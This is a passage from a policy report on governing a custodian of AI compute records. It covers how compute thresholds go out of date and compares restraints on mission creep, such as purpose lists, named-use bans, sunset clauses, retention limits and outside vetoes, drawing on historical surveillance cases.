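| Epoch AI, projection for 2030 | Not given | 235 (61 to 528 in other scenarios) |

The exact figures are very uncertain, since Epoch's scenarios for 2030 differ by a factor of almost nine, but the number rises in all of them. A trigger that covered two developers' models when it was drafted could cover models from dozens of companies a few years later, even if its wording stays the same.

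Epoch found that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers have spent more. The threshold would therefore become outdated even if chip prices stopped falling.

The sample clause for the AI regulator would probably become outdated faster than these figures suggest, because its first test counts all of a customer's computing, whether or not it was for training. If each chip were four times as fast as in the earlier example, a customer could reach 10^26 FLOP in a year with fewer than 2,000 chips instead of 7,900. The reviewer would still have to confirm that training had used that much computing, but would be looking into the business of many more companies.

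Legislators have noticed the problem but have not solved it. The EU AI Act lets the Commission change its 10^25 threshold but provides no formula for doing so, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission had still not committed to a change in April 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the existing threshold.

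California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the most capable models, requires the state's Department of Technology to reassess the law's definitions every year and recommend updates. This requirement is described in a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The department will therefore regularly consider whether the law covers the right companies, but the legislature can ignore its advice.

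A threshold can also rise with the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning tested one that covers every model within a factor of ten of that run. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no growth in the annual number.

If a custodian publishes a relative threshold, such as a tenth of the largest training run, anyone can multiply it by ten and learn how much compute the leading developer used. To prevent this, the custodian would have to round the threshold coarsely or publish it late. A relative threshold might also drop models that still matter, since a model trained with 10^26 FLOP doesn't become safer when a rival trains a bigger one. Developers also keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute.

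It may be right for a rule to cover more companies over time, as long as somebody decides that it should. The sample clause expires every two years, which forces a decision. A drafter could also require the legislature to review the threshold early if the rule covers more than, say, twenty customers in a year. Notices would continue during the review, so a burst of new training runs would not stop enforcement.

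### The case for broader purposes

People who run research data services complain about the drawbacks of approving data use only for narrow purposes. Humpherson, the head of the UK's statistics regulator, gives the example of a researcher who is looking for links between wealth and health and does not know in advance which variables will matter. If the approval names specific variables and those turn out to be the wrong ones, the researcher has to apply again. Humpherson tentatively suggests approving "safe programmes" instead of safe projects, so that one approval would cover a broad area of research and the datasets it needs.

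Ritchie supports the shift, arguing that changing an approved project takes so long that the rules "strongly" encourage researchers to "maximise the data request" at the start. A narrow purpose can therefore give each user access to more data. The argument is plausible, but it is based on experience, and Humpherson gives no figures for how much extra data researchers request.

Other experts told Humpherson that the word "programme" would clarify little, because what one group calls a programme another calls a project. They also said that some COVID-19 studies had gone ahead with broad questions under the existing system. One suggested that data owners publish the conditions every programme must meet to be approved. Synthetic copies and better descriptions of the data would also help researchers plan before they apply.

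Broad approval is also risky, as UK Biobank's exploratory datasets showed. A custodian could have a panel approve a broad research programme, for example on who can afford large-scale AI, but at first give the researcher only regional totals and chip-hours. A data manager could then add columns within a few days, without another panel review, as long as they fell within published limits.

Approval for a programme suits coded records in a trusted research environment, where staff check the outputs, but not a regulator's access to named records. A regulator with approval for a "programme" on frontier AI could ask for almost any large customer's file and truthfully say it was within scope.

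### How to widen a rule openly

OpenSAFELY, a platform that runs researchers' code without letting them see patients' records, began with permission to study COVID-19 only. Pulse reported that NHS England approved its use for other research in early 2025 and wrote to GP practices about it in May. Practices would then receive a formal instruction to make their data available. The GPs, who are legally responsible for the records, therefore heard about the new purpose before it applied to them, whereas their representatives learned about Foresight after the fact that same spring.

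An open decision can still override objections, but it gives objectors a document to dispute. In November 2025 the Department of Health and Social Care was planning a formal direction to let researchers use pandemic data for other studies, despite concerns from doctors' representatives, according to Mediformatica, a health-technology news site.

For compute records, an open amendment would begin by showing the old and new wording side by side. The custodian would run the proposed rule on the previous year's records and publish how many more customers it would have covered, rounded if the number is small. This would let people see that a technical-looking change, such as lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, could raise the number of customers covered from nine to sixty.

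Providers and customers would then have a fixed period to comment, and the body that made the original rule would vote. The custodian should never be able to widen its own rules, although it could narrow them in an emergency. The public log would record the new version, and each later release would cite the version it relied on, so an auditor could tell whether officials had used the new wording before it took effect.

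### How well does each restraint work?

A closed purpose list makes some requests plainly improper. Its main weakness is that it can be read generously, as Foresight shows, and a list of broad headings does not restrain anyone. The purpose in the sample clause, checking whether one customer has met one legal duty, leaves much less room for interpretation. Even then, someone outside the custodian has to rule on disputed cases and publish the rulings, or private interpretations will widen the list.

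A ban on named uses works better where drafters can foresee which uses will be tempting. Germany's motorway toll for lorries uses cameras and onboard devices that could track vehicles across the country. After a local court let police obtain toll data in 2003, the legislature added a sentence forbidding anyone to transfer, use or seize the data under any other law. The interior minister called for police access in 2005, after a murder at a motorway car park, but the ban stayed. TraceTogether had no such provision until February 2021. A custodian's founding law should contain one and name the uses people fear most, such as tax collection, trade negotiation and choosing suppliers for government contracts. A ban doesn't cover uses nobody has thought of, so the law needs the closed list as well.

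A sunset clause forces a vote on whether to renew a power, but legislators can keep renewing it. Congress renewed the legal authority behind the American telephone-records programme several times before letting it lapse. Legislators can also widen a power when they renew it. In April 2024 Congress extended Section 702, a surveillance law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies, for two years. The same Act expanded the kinds of company that must help, to include many that merely have access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Because the deadline was close, members had to weigh that change against losing the whole power. Renewal and widening should therefore need separate votes. Expiry has drawbacks too, as Australia's data-sharing agencies may find in April 2027.

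Published release counts can show growth that no single decision would reveal, provided the custodian breaks them down by recipient and legal ground. If Singapore had published such counts, the row for the police would have shown one request where the public had been told to expect none. The American telephone statistics showed the volume of records but not whether each one was necessary. Counts also miss expansion like Foresight's, where a single approved project changed its nature. They can curb growth only if someone with the power to act reads them.

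Delay gives people time to object before a change affects them. TraceTogether's operators revised its privacy statement on the day of Tan's answer in Parliament, so users found out too late to choose. If the European Commission changes the AI Act's threshold, the new figure takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the member states object within three months. Eurodac's police access began two years after the vote, mostly to allow time for technical work, and the delay did not change the outcome. A ninety-day delay before changes to compute rules take effect would let a customer go to court, or let a provider stop depositing records if deposits are voluntary. Officials will say that emergencies can't wait, which is a good reason to include an emergency clause in the rules from the start.

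Short retention limits every kind of expansion, because a deleted record can't be used for a new purpose or given to a new recipient. TraceTogether deleted contact data from phones after 25 days, so the police could never have used it to reconstruct a suspect's contacts from the previous year. The custodian can't delete records that quickly if its trigger counts use over 365 days, but the count needs only weekly totals under each customer's code. The custodian could keep those totals for thirteen months, and keep the more revealing cluster-level data only for customers on course to reach the threshold. Early deletion does make audits harder, since nobody can recalculate a total from deleted bills. The custodian should therefore keep the evidence behind each release until an auditor has checked it.

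An outside veto is the strongest restraint on a change that officials want and the public hasn't noticed. The European Parliament's rejection of the first SWIFT deal in 2010 led to a revised one. England's doctors had no formal veto over Foresight, but their complaint paused it. A custodian's outside body should be able to block a wider rule but not a release under the existing one, to avoid a repeat of Australia's unused Act. Deciding who should hold the veto is difficult. If the providers held it, they would probably block every change. A panel that includes providers, researchers and someone appointed by the courts would be harder for any one interest to control.

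### A later statute

In most countries, a legislature can undo an earlier legislature's laws. When people answered the 1940 US census, the law protected the confidentiality of their answers. The Second War Powers Act of 1942 suspended that protection. In 2007, the historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer showed that the Census Bureau had given the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area in 1943. The protection returned in 1947, four years after the disclosure.

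The table shows what a new statute could do to each restraint.

| Restraint | Does it survive a later statute? |
|---|---|
| Closed purpose list | No, the statute can add a purpose |
| Ban on named uses | No, but the legislature normally has to lift the ban expressly |
| Sunset clause | No, the statute can extend or remove the date |
| Release counts | No, the statute can make some releases secret |
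| Delay | No, the statute can take effect at once |
| Short retention | Yes for deleted records, but the statute can require longer retention from then on |
| Outside veto | Only if it rests on a constitution, a treaty or someone beyond the legislature's reach |

Courts can sometimes enforce a higher law against a statute. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that had required telephone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications for at least six months, because it interfered too much with fundamental rights. The ruling came eight years after the directive was adopted, and companies kept the records in the meantime. AI developers may also find it harder than private individuals to win on privacy grounds.

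One of the decryption keys could be held in another country, so that a new domestic law alone could not force the names to be decrypted. Under the three-of-five arrangement, this would work only if the foreign holder's key were always required, since three domestic holders could otherwise decrypt the names without it. The foreign holder could then also block lawful releases, or come under pressure from its own government. Few legislatures would accept that for records they regard as important to national security. It is more realistic to set a retention period for each kind of record at the start, and to have the custodian's software delete records when that period ends unless a logged release or a court case depends on them.
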